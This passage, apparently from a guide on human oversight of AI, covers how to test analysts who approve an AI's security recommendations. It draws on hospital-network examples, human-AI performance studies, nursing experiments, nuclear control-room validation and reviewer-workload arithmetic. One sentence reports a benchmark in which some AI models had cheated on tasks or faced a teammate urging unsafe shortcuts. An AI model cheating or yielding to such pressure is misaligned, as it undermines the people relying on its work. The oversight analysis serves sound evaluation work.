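Yu and colleagues think reviewers probably became less careful, because reviewers whose trust was well founded would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But reviewers also write fewer comments when they find fewer faults. The agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. If it improved, both the approvals and the drop in comments could be justified. The typical delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may reflect a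 growing backlog rather than longer inspections.

Anthropic found a different change among users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about nine per cent of turns, compared with five per cent for users with around ten sessions (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work). Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

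That is plausible, but users don't always interrupt because they caught a mistake. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of interruptions, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Other users stopped the agent because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more guidance. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more than others from the start.

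Fewer interventions can also accompany better results. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so the improvement is less certain than the fall in interventions.

Overall approval rates leave the same uncertainty. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests for single actions but reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents. Anthropic takes the 97 per cent as a sign that many people approve by reflex. Plans may simply contain more to disagree with, however, while most single actions are routine. If e is the share of proposals that are wrong,

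approval rate = e × wrong approval rate + (1 − e) × (1 − wrong rejection rate)

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 recommendations at the hospital are wrong. One analyst refuses those 30 and approves the rest. Another approves all 30 and refuses 30 correct ones. Both have an approval rate of 97 per cent, but the first has made no errors and the second has made 60. The hospital could not tell them apart even with an accurate value for e. As with override rates, it has to know which recommendations were wrong.

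### Results across many experiments

Researchers have also combined experiments to find out whether people do better with AI on average. In an analysis dated 26 October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content. An effect size here is one comparison between two levels of performance, and a single experiment can provide several. The researchers expressed each as Hedges' g:

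g = (average with AI − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

They also applied a correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely results vary within the groups, so g puts tasks that are scored differently on one scale. If analysts alone caught an average of 80 test attacks out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.53 would mean that analysts with AI caught about 85.

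People with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53), which is called augmentation. But they did worse on average than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35), so on average there was no synergy. Only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison, because most experiments had not tested the AI by itself. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier analysis by the same researchers, found a similar pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies, most of them on older kinds of AI.

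| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes, compared with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| g, compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes, compared with the better of the two alone | 370 | 171 |
| g, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. Real differences, rather than chance, accounted for an estimated 92.9 per cent of the variation between results for augmentation in 2026 and 93.8 per cent for synergy (the I² statistic). The experiments measured things as different as speed, accuracy and creative quality, and some combinations did far better or worse than the average. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, so the average gain of 0.53 may be too high. Without the most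 unusual experiments, the shortfall against the better performer shrank to −0.20.

In the 2026 analysis, AI agents searched for papers, screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second AI, from a different developer, agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions after full reading. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30 papers. But different AI models can make the same mistakes, so the researchers want larger independent audits. The results agree with the 2024 analysis, so extraction errors are less likely to have produced the main pattern.

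The 2024 analysis is closer to reserved actions in one respect, because a person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of its systems. People and AI together did better than either alone when the person was stronger (g = 0.46) and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. People alone classified bird images correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. When the task was detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. A possible explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

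On this pattern, the hospital's analyst should benefit from her AI, since she catches more attacks than it does. But the pattern is an average over other tasks, so her AI could still do more harm by failing to warn her of some attacks than good by warning her of others.

In the 2026 study, combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of the task. The difference appeared whether combinations were compared with people alone (p = 0.005) or with the better of the two (p = 0.031). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one. The researchers call the finding exploratory because they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and because experiments with divided work may differ in other ways. In the 2024 study, only three experiments had assigned separate parts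 in advance, too few to establish a benefit. The idea does suggest that the hospital could have the AI search the logs while the analyst telephones the ward and the backup team, instead of having her repeat the AI's whole diagnosis.

### Learning when to rely on the AI

People may also do badly in experiments because they get no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment had one session, 30 trials, no practice and no outcome feedback, so participants never found out which answers were correct. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

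The average g for synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations and feedback, g was 0.30, though the range of plausible values included zero. With explanations but no feedback, g was −0.31, and the whole range was below zero. Feedback may let people discover when a convincing explanation accompanies a wrong answer. But the estimate of 0.30 comes from only 24 effect sizes, and none of the experiments varied only feedback, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

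A SOC does not provide feedback this good by itself. If the analyst isolates a healthy server, the ward will probably call within minutes, but an attack she missed may stay hidden for months. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. Only one in 50 of the new model's recommendations is wrong, so even prompt feedback would mostly confirm that the model was right, and could encourage the analyst to check less. The hospital could instead investigate a sample of past cases and discuss the mistakes with its analysts, both their own and the AI's, including attacks the AI did not warn about.

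## Testing people and AI together before deployment

The hospital can measure how its analysts and its AI work together before it gives the AI access to a live server. It gives them realistic alerts whose causes it already knows, and compares their results with what the analysts achieve today.

### The reserved action and the comparison

Before choosing any cases, the assessor names the reserved action, here isolating a clinical server, and decides what counts as harm. The hospital should also agree in advance how heavily to weigh a missed attack, a needless isolation and a late one, and which result would stop it from using the AI. If it waits until the results are in, people who want the AI may choose weights that favour it.

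The deployment decision should rest on a comparison between analysts using the AI and analysts working as they do now. If the night analyst normally has monitoring software and a colleague she can phone, she should have them in the test. Taking them away would make the AI look more useful than it is.

The tester can also score the AI's recommendations as if nobody had reviewed them. This AI-alone arm (one of the conditions the trial compares) is only diagnostic, because hospital policy forbids the AI to isolate clinical servers. The hospital would gain from introducing the AI as long as its analysts did better with it than they do today, even if the AI alone did better still, as often happens in experiments where the AI outperforms people working alone.

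The AI-alone results help locate a problem. If the analysts rejected 40 correct recommendations, a more accurate model may not help, and the hospital should find out why they didn't believe the AI. If the AI and the analysts failed on the same attacks, both may need more evidence.

A test can compare more than one way for people to use the AI. *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) outlines a trial on real software faults with four conditions: people alone, AI alone, people and AI working at the same time, and people and AI working at different times. The hospital could compare analysts who see the AI's diagnosis immediately with analysts who record their own first. It would then know whether recording a diagnosis first catches enough extra attacks to justify the time it takes.

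### Choosing cases

Past incidents provide many test cases with known answers, but they don't include attacks that nobody detected. To fill the gap, the hospital can pay security testers to stage attacks on a copy of its network. It should also avoid testing analysts on incidents they handled themselves.

*Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) is guidance for Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff who review the design and testing of control rooms. Under this guidance, a test should not favour scenarios that are easy to run, follow the textbook or can only end well, because these can make a system look better than it is. Tests should also include heavy workloads, sudden bursts of signals after a quiet spell, fatigue, and failures of instruments and displays. Some scenarios should provoke mistakes so that testers can see whether the operators recover.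 For the hospital, a suitable scenario might be an alert at four in the morning, after three quiet hours, with a report that names the wrong server.

The cases also need to include enough of the AI's mistakes to show how analysts handle them. A thousand ordinary recommendations from the new model would contain only about 20 wrong ones, so testers add more. But if every third recommendation is wrong, the analysts will notice and may check harder than they would at work, which makes the wrong approval rate look lower than it is. Spreading the wrong recommendations over many sessions reduces this distortion but takes more of the analysts' time.

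### The nursing experiment

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, developed a method called Joint Activity Testing for this kind of problem. The tester chooses cases on which the AI does well, moderately and badly, and examines people's performance at each level separately. The three describe their largest experiment in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care and rated how concerned they were about each patient, on a scale up to 10. There were four conditions:

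- no AI
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data in the patient's readings
- both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants' judgements of the patients were 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when the predictions were most misleading.

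These percentages compare the change in participants' concern with how well they told emergencies from other patients without AI, so 100 per cent worse doesn't mean twice as many mistakes. Suppose that without AI they rated emergencies at 7 on average and other patients at 4, a gap of three points. A misleading prediction that lowered their concern about an emergency patient from 7 to 4 would count as 100 per cent worse, because they would worry no more about that patient than about one who was not in danger. At 120 per cent worse, the rating would be 3.4. An accurate prediction that raised the rating from 7 to 8.8 would count as 60 per cent better.

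Working without AI, participants easily handled cases that the algorithm struggled with. When those cases came with a misleading prediction, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Separate tests would not have revealed this problem, because they would have suggested that the participants and the algorithm complemented each other.

Adding the annotations to the predictions did not significantly change the results, and the annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Performance collapsed even when the annotated data did not support the wrong prediction, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Rayo thinks the solid red bar used to show the prediction overwhelmed everything else on the screen. If so, the display may have affected the result as much as the explanations did, and a plainer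 display might give a different result.

Morey and his colleagues conclude that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and that the AI changed how they thought rather than how hard they tried. The evidence that the ratings changed is stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

How far the result applies to a working ward is uncertain. Most participants were undergraduates with varying clinical training who took part through a course activity, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few for a reliable separate estimate. The researchers accounted for clinical experience in their analysis, and they write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. But experienced nurses on their own ward can also look at the patient and ask a colleague. The experiment had only ten cases, so the AI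 can have been most misleading in only a few. Participants also rated their concern without having to act on it. A lower rating might or might not have stopped a nurse from calling a doctor, so a test of a reserved action should record whether the person takes it.

### Real operators in realistic conditions

In the nuclear industry, the final test of a control room uses the people who will work in it. The NRC calls this integrated system validation. It tests whether equipment, software, procedures and staff together support safe operation of the plant. The test usually takes place on a simulator that reproduces the whole control room.

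The participants should be licensed operators, not instructors or engineers. The plant should not use members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, or crews picked because they perform well. Participants receive much the same training as ordinary staff until their performance stops changing, but they don't practise on the test scenarios. Analysts who are new to the AI would likewise need practice before the hospital starts scoring them, though this practice can't reproduce the effect of months of good advice. Kulveit and colleagues add that people differ in their skill at working with AI, so the hospital should measure that skill and compare groups that have a similar mix of it.

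Testers can bias the results by giving participants small cues or scoring generously. For this reason, members of the validation team must not have worked on the design, although they may belong to the same organisation. Participants may also try harder because they know someone is watching. Standard instructions reduce the bias from testers, but participants will still know they are in a test.

The simulator has to include displays that the scenario doesn't require, because neighbouring displays can affect how operators use the ones they need. It should also reproduce the room's noise and any delays in the data. Test staff play the people outside the control room and, as far as possible, answer from a script. At the hospital, a tester could play the ward nurse and the backup team, with prepared answers to the questions an analyst is likely to ask. If the real backup team seldom answers the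 telephone at night, the tester should answer just as rarely.

Random assignment works badly with a handful of crews, so the NRC prefers to give each crew a similar range of scenarios and to vary their order. A hospital with ten analysts can do the same. Half of them see each case with the AI and half without it, and nobody sees the same case twice.

The guidance requires plants to say beforehand which measures decide whether the design passes and which only help to explain the result. Each measure needs a criterion, which may come from an engineering requirement, an existing system that everyone accepts, the record of several earlier systems, or expert judgement. The hospital would naturally use today's practice as its criterion, although it may also want an absolute limit on needless isolations. If the design fails a pass/fail measure, the plant has to resolve the problem before using the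 design.

Even a careful simulation differs from real work. The NRC tells applicants to leave a margin of error, because performance may vary more in real work than in the test, and to write down the test's limitations, such as the lack of any conflict between safety and production. The hospital's test has this limitation because no ward manager calls to complain that the medication records have disappeared.

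### What to record

The outcomes that the hospital defined as harm come first, but it also needs to know how they came about.

| Measure | How the hospital counts it |
|---|---|
| Missed attacks | Attacks in which the server stayed connected, including those with no warning from the AI |
| Wrong approval and wrong rejection rates | Separately for each analyst and each type of case |
| Time | Minutes from the alert to the isolation command, for every case |
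| Recovery | Share of needless isolations that analysts noticed and reversed, and how long this took |

Testers should time tasks with the system's clock rather than ask participants how long they took. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20 per cent faster.

Recovery from a mistake needs its own test scenarios. An analyst who approves a wrong recommendation from the AI can still limit the harm if she notices that the suspicious traffic came from the backup service. The tester can continue the scenario after the isolation, have the "ward" report that its records are missing, and see whether the analyst questions the AI's diagnosis or looks for another explanation.

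What a test should emphasize depends on the person's role. Where an AI recommends and a person decides, Kulveit and colleagues would give priority to how well the person's reliance on the AI matches its reliability and how good her overrides are. Where the AI decides and the person supervises, they would measure how many errors she detects and whether her attention lasts. The hospital could test decisions about clinical servers in short sessions, but testing supervision of the office laptops requires sessions long enough for attention to fade.

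### How many people and cases

Suppose that analysts see 300 wrong recommendations in a test and refuse them all. Their true wrong approval rate could still be above zero. The usual upper bound is the rate, r, at which such a clean result would occur only five per cent of the time. For n independent judgements,

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 300 judgements, the 95 per cent upper bound is about one per cent.

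But the 300 judgements are not independent if ten analysts made 30 each. A careful analyst will catch most wrong recommendations and a hasty one will miss many, so her later judgements add less information than another person's would. The within-person correlation, ρ, expresses how alike one person's results are. It is 0 if they resemble each other no more than different people's results, and 1 if each person either approves every wrong recommendation or refuses every one. If each person makes m judgements,

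effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.1), or about 77, so the upper bound rises to about four per cent.

Giving the same ten analysts more cases would help only a little. At this correlation, their effective sample can't exceed 100, however many cases they judge, so the bound stays at about three per cent or higher. Sixty analysts judging five wrong recommendations each would lower the bound to 1.4 per cent. Few hospitals employ 60 security analysts, so several hospitals might have to run the test together.

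The correlation is itself uncertain. If nobody approved a wrong recommendation, the results contain no differences between people from which to estimate it, and the assessor has to use a value from another test. The effective sample is smaller still if all ten analysts judge the same 30 wrong recommendations, because one deceptive report can mislead most of them at once. With 462 participants, the nursing experiment provides fairly precise estimates for those ten cases, but much less information about other patients.

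The harm determines how tight the bound must be. With the new model, a wrong approval rate of four per cent would mean fewer than one needless isolation in 1,000 recommendations. A hospital that can accept this has no reason to recruit more analysts to tighten the bound.

Most tests will also find some wrong approvals. If the analysts wrongly approved 90 of the 300, the estimated rate of wrong approvals would be 30 per cent. The margin of error would be about five percentage points either way if the judgements were independent, and about ten if the effective sample were 77.

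### Results by type of case

Testers include many rare or difficult cases because otherwise they would see too few to measure performance on them. The plain average of their results therefore does not reflect performance in an ordinary month. To estimate that, the hospital multiplies the result for each type of case by that type's share of real cases and adds the products.

Suppose that it tests a revised version of its AI on equal numbers of three types of attack:

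| Type of attack | Share of real attacks | Missed today | Missed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common malware | 70% | 15% | 7% |
| Stolen password | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Slow data theft | 10% | 35% | 70% |
| Plain average | | 26.7% | 32.3% |
| Average weighted by share | | 20% | 15.9% |

The AI appears harmful in an unweighted average, but the correctly weighted average shows that it reduces the share of missed attacks from 20 to 15.9 per cent.

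The weighted average is the better forecast, but it should not replace the separate results. With the AI, analysts miss twice as many slow data thefts as they do without it, and one such theft could expose the records of every patient. Attackers also choose their methods, and if slow thefts grew from 10 to 20 per cent of attacks while the other two types stayed in the same proportion to each other, the AI's advantage would disappear. The shares are also uncertain, because they are based on detected attacks and slow thefts are the most likely to go undetected. Given the separate results, the hospital might use the AI for malware and stolen passwords and have an analyst look for slow thefts without it.

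AI Frontiers likewise advises testers to consider separately the cases in which the AI itself excels, struggles and fails, because frequent small gains can hide a rare catastrophe. It also warns against simply patching each failure that a test reveals, because no test finds every failure and a patch can add new ones. People therefore need to get better at recognising and recovering from failures that nobody predicted.

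### Randomising the advice in live work

A simulation can't include every kind of case that occurs in service. The hospital could follow the simulation with a limited live trial, but may not learn which decisions were right. For example, once the analyst isolates a server, the suspicious traffic stops, and she may never find out whether it would have done harm.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compare people with and without AI despite this gap. The AI produces a recommendation for every case, but the person sees it only in cases chosen at random. The person makes every decision, so the trial is possible even where law or policy reserves the action for people.

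Suppose the hospital divides 2,000 alerts at random into two groups of 1,000. Without the AI's advice, analysts leave 700 servers connected, of which 660 are harmless and 40 are under attack. With the advice, they leave 665 connected, of which 640 are harmless and 25 are under attack. Because the alerts were divided at random, both groups should contain about the same number of harmless ones. The analysts must therefore have isolated about 20 more harmless servers when they had the advice, although nobody knows which ones. The advice prevented about 15 missed attacks and caused about 20 needless isolations, so it was worth having only if a needless isolation is less than about three quarters as bad as a missed attack.

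Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person without a deposit or to require cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula based on age and criminal history. The formula is far simpler than current AI, but the judge is in much the same position as the analyst.

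In the 1,891 first-arrest cases, seeing the recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it from about 70 per cent to 75, but did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Measuring agreement alone would have shown that the advice had influence, but not that it had no measurable benefit. The researchers describe the data as interim and the analysis as an illustration of the method, so it is not a final assessment of the formula.

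The researchers could also estimate how the formula would have done alone, although it never decided a case. Where the judge released someone, they knew the outcome and could check the formula's recommendation against it. Where the judge and the formula both chose bail, there was no difference to measure. That left uncertainty only about the cases in which the judge required bail and the formula would not have, which were less than a tenth of the total. By assuming the best and then the worst about these cases, the researchers obtained a range for the difference. The formula would have done significantly worse than the judge on missed court dates and new violent crime, with more needless bail. A hospital could estimate how its AI would perform alone in the same way, without letting the AI isolate a server.

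The method depends on assumptions that a SOC may not meet. One is that advice on earlier cases does not affect later decisions. An analyst who sees the AI's advice on every other alert may learn from it or start checking less, and either could change how she judges the alerts without advice. The hospital could randomise whole shifts or analysts instead, though this would reduce the effective sample size. The recorded outcomes for servers left connected also have to be correct, and an attack that stays hidden for months would be recorded as harmless. Decisions are also scored by what would have happened without the action, so isolating a server can count as the right choice even if it would not have stopped the intruder.

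### Cost, and AI in place of people

Few researchers have tested AI with working professionals on live cases. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 reports, 13 of them on systems that met all its criteria for agentic AI. Only two of those 13 reports evaluated nurses and AI in live work. The evidence did not establish that these systems reduced nurses' total workload for a complete episode of care, including checking and correction.

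The obvious reason is that testing people and AI together is expensive. Someone has to obtain ethical approval, recruit participants and take them away from their jobs, whereas a developer can run a model on a fixed set of questions overnight. The people who developed Joint Activity Testing admit that the method is expensive and slow and requires expertise, and they are writing software and a guide to make it easier.

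Kulveit and colleagues reply that testers can share platforms, hire participants online and save the largest tests for promising systems. Shared platforms would suit hospitals well, but online participants would not, because reserved actions are usually restricted to people with a particular licence or job, and the test has to measure those people's judgement. Their main argument is that tests of AI alone steer developers towards replacing people. Even an organisation that doubts this needs to know how its own staff will respond to an AI's advice.

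Their proposal has three tiers. Developers first test the model alone to screen for basic ability. Next, they use substitutes for human participants while they refine how people and AI will work together. Finally, they test with real people when the system is close to deployment. The hospital could run each new version of its AI on old alerts and discard the versions that perform badly, try out screen designs with simulated analysts, and then ask its real analysts to test only the version it intends to use.

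The substitutes can be AI models trained on records of people's behaviour. They are cheap to run and don't get bored, but Kulveit and colleagues expect current ones to underrepresent cognitive biases, fatigue, emotions and the variety of real users, and recommend them only for screening and early development. A simulated analyst could reveal that the display leaves out the server's full name, but its wrong approval rate would be a poor guide to a person's at the end of a night shift.

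Stand-ins are more useful for testing how an AI treats its colleagues. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) placed 18 AI models in small teams with other models and a teammate scripted to cause trouble, for instance by urging an unsafe shortcut or failing to mention an important fact. They scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone, so that its failures reflected poor teamwork rather than a lack of ability. The best model scored 82.2 out of 100, and models of nearly equal general capability differed by up to 11 points.

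The strongest models almost always resisted unsafe pressure, but their pass rate was 81 per cent when they had to take over a task in which a weaker model had cheated, compared with 97 per cent when nothing had gone wrong. A hospital could use such a test to reject an AI that never asks the analyst whether the backup service has changed. It would still need to test its own analysts to find out whether they answer correctly and what they do when the AI is wrong anyway.

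## Whether the person can act in time

Even if the hospital's analyst judges an AI's recommendation correctly, the intruder may reach other machines before she isolates the server. An organisation that reserves an urgent action for people therefore has to know how much time they will have, how much they will need, and how often they will act too late.

### Time available and time required

NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 guide to what operators do during a fire, defines the time available as the period from the cue for an action to the harm that follows if nobody takes it. The time required is how long the person needs after the cue to complete the action. The difference between them is the time margin:

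time margin = time available − time required

Suppose an intruder needs 20 minutes to get from the medication server to other machines, and the monitoring software raises an alert after five. The analyst then has 15 minutes to act. If she takes six, her margin is nine minutes.

Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* starts timing earlier, at the event that begins the accident, and treats the delay before the cue as a separate quantity. This suits AI better because an AI may spend several minutes gathering logs before it reports, or work on an incident alone before handing it over. If the hospital starts timing when the AI's report appears, it will record fast responses even when the report came too late for anyone to help.

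An AI can also change how long the analyst needs once she has the cue:

| Part of the response | How an AI can shorten it | How an AI can lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Puts the urgent alert first | Buries it among minor requests |
| Understanding | Gathers and compares the logs | Gives a wrong diagnosis that she has to disprove |
| Deciding | Recommends an action and lists its effects | Offers several options to compare |
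| Obtaining authority | Sends the evidence to a manager | Asks for approval of each small step |
| Carrying out the action | Prepares the command and checks that it worked | Prepares a faulty command that she has to correct |

The hospital's duty analyst can isolate a server on her own authority. If an analyst needs a manager's agreement, waiting for the manager to answer the phone at night may take longer than all the other steps combined, and a faster AI diagnosis does not shorten that wait.

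### How nuclear regulators credit a manual action

A nuclear plant "credits" a manual action when its safety analysis counts on operators to perform it. This matters for digital protection systems because a single software fault could disable every copy at once. If an accident happened at the same time, operators might have to start the safety equipment by hand. The NRC's earlier guidance allowed plants to credit this action if no protective action was needed for the first 30 minutes. NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Human Factors Issues* (2008) describes how a plant can justify crediting manual actions, including those that operators must take sooner.

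The plant first estimates the time available and the time required. It bases the time available on a realistic analysis of how the reactor would behave. For the time required, it lists the actions in order and estimates how long each part would take, including diagnosis, from sources such as interviews with operators, past events and mock-ups of the controls. It may rely only on alarms and displays that would still work after the software fault. It must also assume the smallest crew its licence allows, or add the time needed to call in more people.

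The plant then adds a margin for mistakes. The NRC accepts a margin equal to the longest time operators would need to recover from any single credible error. If the hospital's analyst could enter the wrong server name and would need four minutes to notice and correct it, the hospital would plan for ten minutes instead of six.

Published response times are a poor substitute for this work. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets the minimum time a plant's design must allow before its analysis may count on an operator's action. But according to the catalogue GlobalSpec, the standard is not meant for working out how long operators actually take. The NRC also warns that engineers validated the intervals on analogue controls, so the intervals may not suit digital ones. For the same reason, the hospital should not assume that response times from before it had the AI still apply.

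At a new plant, people who did not make the time estimates check them with at least two methods, such as walking through the procedure with operators or using a partial simulator. All plants then time every licensed crew on a full simulator as part of integrated system validation. The crews' average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be shorter than the time available. If the plant can't find a manual response that passes, it must install an automatic backup that differs from the protection system.

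After approval, the plant monitors whether operators can still perform the action reliably, since new equipment, procedures or training may change this. It doesn't have to repeat the full validation regularly. An updated AI model could also change an analyst's response time, even if her screen looks the same.

NRC's *Manual Operator Actions in Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses* (2014) announced the final version of this guidance. The NRC refused commenters' requests to allow credit for actions outside the main control room or in procedures other than the emergency ones. Its later position (2024) still accepts manual action "within an acceptable timeframe" as a backup. For critical safety functions, it also normally requires displays and manual controls that the same software fault is unlikely to disable. An analyst who can read logs and isolate servers only through the AI's own interface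 has no such backup if the AI fails.

The fire guide distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. If operators finish in time in one attempt out of three, the action is feasible but not necessarily reliable. A successful demonstration may leave out smoke, a locked door, or an operator being on the far side of the plant when the fire starts, so the NRC looks for more time than the demonstration took. If several hours are available for a simple action, a short justification may be enough. If operators have only tens of minutes for a complicated one, the plant may be unable to show that it is reliable. Deciding within 15 minutes whether to isolate a server is complicated, even though isolating it is simple.

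Fire procedures can save time by settling some decisions in advance. Operators take "preventive" actions as soon as they have detected and located a fire, without further diagnosis. The hospital could similarly tell analysts to isolate any clinical server that contacts an address on a list of known attackers. The analyst would only have to confirm the match, but she would be less likely to discover a harmless explanation for the contact.

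### The limit in process safety

Chemical plants and refineries commonly use a blunter rule, which assumes that an operator's response to an alarm fails at least one time in ten. The rule comes from layer of protection analysis, a method in which engineers estimate how much each layer of protection reduces the frequency of an accident. By convention, they credit the operator's response with at most a tenfold reduction. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in these industries, sets the same limit for a layer that depends on the plant's ordinary control system, as most alarms do.

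The ceiling accounts for alarms that never sound and operators who misunderstand them, as well as for late responses. It is the most credit engineers may claim, and a plant must still show that the operator has enough time to act before claiming any. If the hospital followed the rule, it would assume a failure rate of at least ten per cent even if its analyst was late in only six per cent of tests.

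### A faster analyst who is late more often

A positive margin on a typical night doesn't guarantee a timely response, because some responses take much longer than others. The lognormal distribution is a common way to describe such times. It means that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, so most responses are fairly quick and a few are very slow. The probability of being late is

P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(time available / median time) / σ)

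Here ln is the natural logarithm, Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. Suppose that σ is 0.6 and the analyst's median time is six minutes. About two thirds of her responses then take between 3.3 and 11 minutes. The first three rows below use that σ:

| Situation | Median time | Time available | σ | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
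| No AI | 6 min | 15 min | 0.6 | 6.3% |
| AI helps her work faster | 4 min | 15 min | 0.6 | 1.4% |
| AI also hands over 7 minutes late | 4 min | 8 min | 0.6 | 12.4% |
| AI hands over on time, but her times vary more | 4 min | 15 min | 0.9 | 7.1% |

Without the AI, the analyst typically has nine minutes to spare but is still late about six per cent of the time. The AI saves her two minutes, which cuts this to 1.4 per cent. But if the AI's alert reaches her seven minutes later than the old one did, she is late about twice as often as she was without the AI. If it arrives five minutes later, she is late as often as before, because the ten minutes she has left are 2.5 times her new median time of four minutes, and the original 15 minutes were 2.5 times her old median of six.

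In the last row, the analyst's median and mean times both fall with the AI, yet she is late slightly more often than without it. When the AI is right, she may confirm its diagnosis in two minutes, but when it is wrong, she may have to abandon that diagnosis and start again. A hospital that reported only average response times would record this as an improvement.

These percentages depend on the assumed shape of the distribution, and a test gives little information about the slowest responses. At a true rate of 1.4 per cent, 100 timed responses would include only one or two late ones on average. The hospital can rely less on the formula by requiring, as the NRC does, that each analyst's measured time plus a margin fit within the time available.

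### More requests than one person can review

So far, we have assumed that the analyst starts work as soon as the alert arrives. For actions during a fire, the NRC helps ensure a prompt start by keeping the people who may have to perform them free of competing duties, such as firefighting. At the hospital, approving minor requests can become a competing duty.

Suppose the hospital also requires approval before the AI locks an account or blocks an internet address. The AI makes 40 requests an hour, and a proper review takes two minutes. That is 80 minutes of work an hour, so one analyst must skim, leave requests waiting or refuse some unread. If she gives each request two minutes in order of arrival, the backlog grows by ten every hour. After three hours, a new request waits an hour for review, which is far too long if it concerns the medication server.

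Queues also form when she has enough time on average, because requests do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each takes s minutes to review, the average wait in minutes is

average wait = ρs / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of her time that reviews take up. With two-minute reviews, the average wait is one minute if she is busy half the time, four minutes at 80 per cent and nine minutes at 90 per cent. A request that waits nine minutes leaves her only six of her 15, so with a median time of six minutes she would be late half the time. A real attack may also trigger many requests at once, which makes the waits longest when they matter most.

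To keep up, she would have to skim each request in 90 seconds. That may harm her judgement, but neither Anthropic's test with dangerous commands nor the study of medical experts under time pressure measured how review quality changes with the number of requests an hour. The hospital could measure this by giving its analysts 20, 30 and 40 requests an hour in a simulation, with the same proportion of seeded errors each time.

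Skimming can also create more work. Suppose the AI is wrong in two per cent of requests, and the analyst approves 30 per cent of the wrong ones in a full review but 50 per cent when she skims. In 100 hours, the AI makes 4,000 requests, of which 80 are wrong, and she approves 40 of those when skimming. If she spends half an hour fixing each one, she loses 12 minutes of every hour. She then has 72 seconds for each request instead of 90, and will probably approve even more mistakes.

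### Comparing the remedies

The hospital can change the number of requests, how it presents them, what happens when time runs out, or the number of reviewers. The table compares these choices over the same 100 hours. It leaves out correct requests that the analyst reads but refuses, and the time spent correcting mistakes.

| Arrangement | Wrong actions that go ahead | Correct requests refused unread |
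|---|---|---|
| Skim all 40 an hour | 40 | 0 |
| Review 30 an hour, approve the rest automatically | 38 | 0 |
| Review 30 an hour, refuse the rest automatically | 18 | 980 |
| Let 15 low-risk requests an hour proceed without approval | 31 | 0 |
| Group requests by incident | 24 | 0 |
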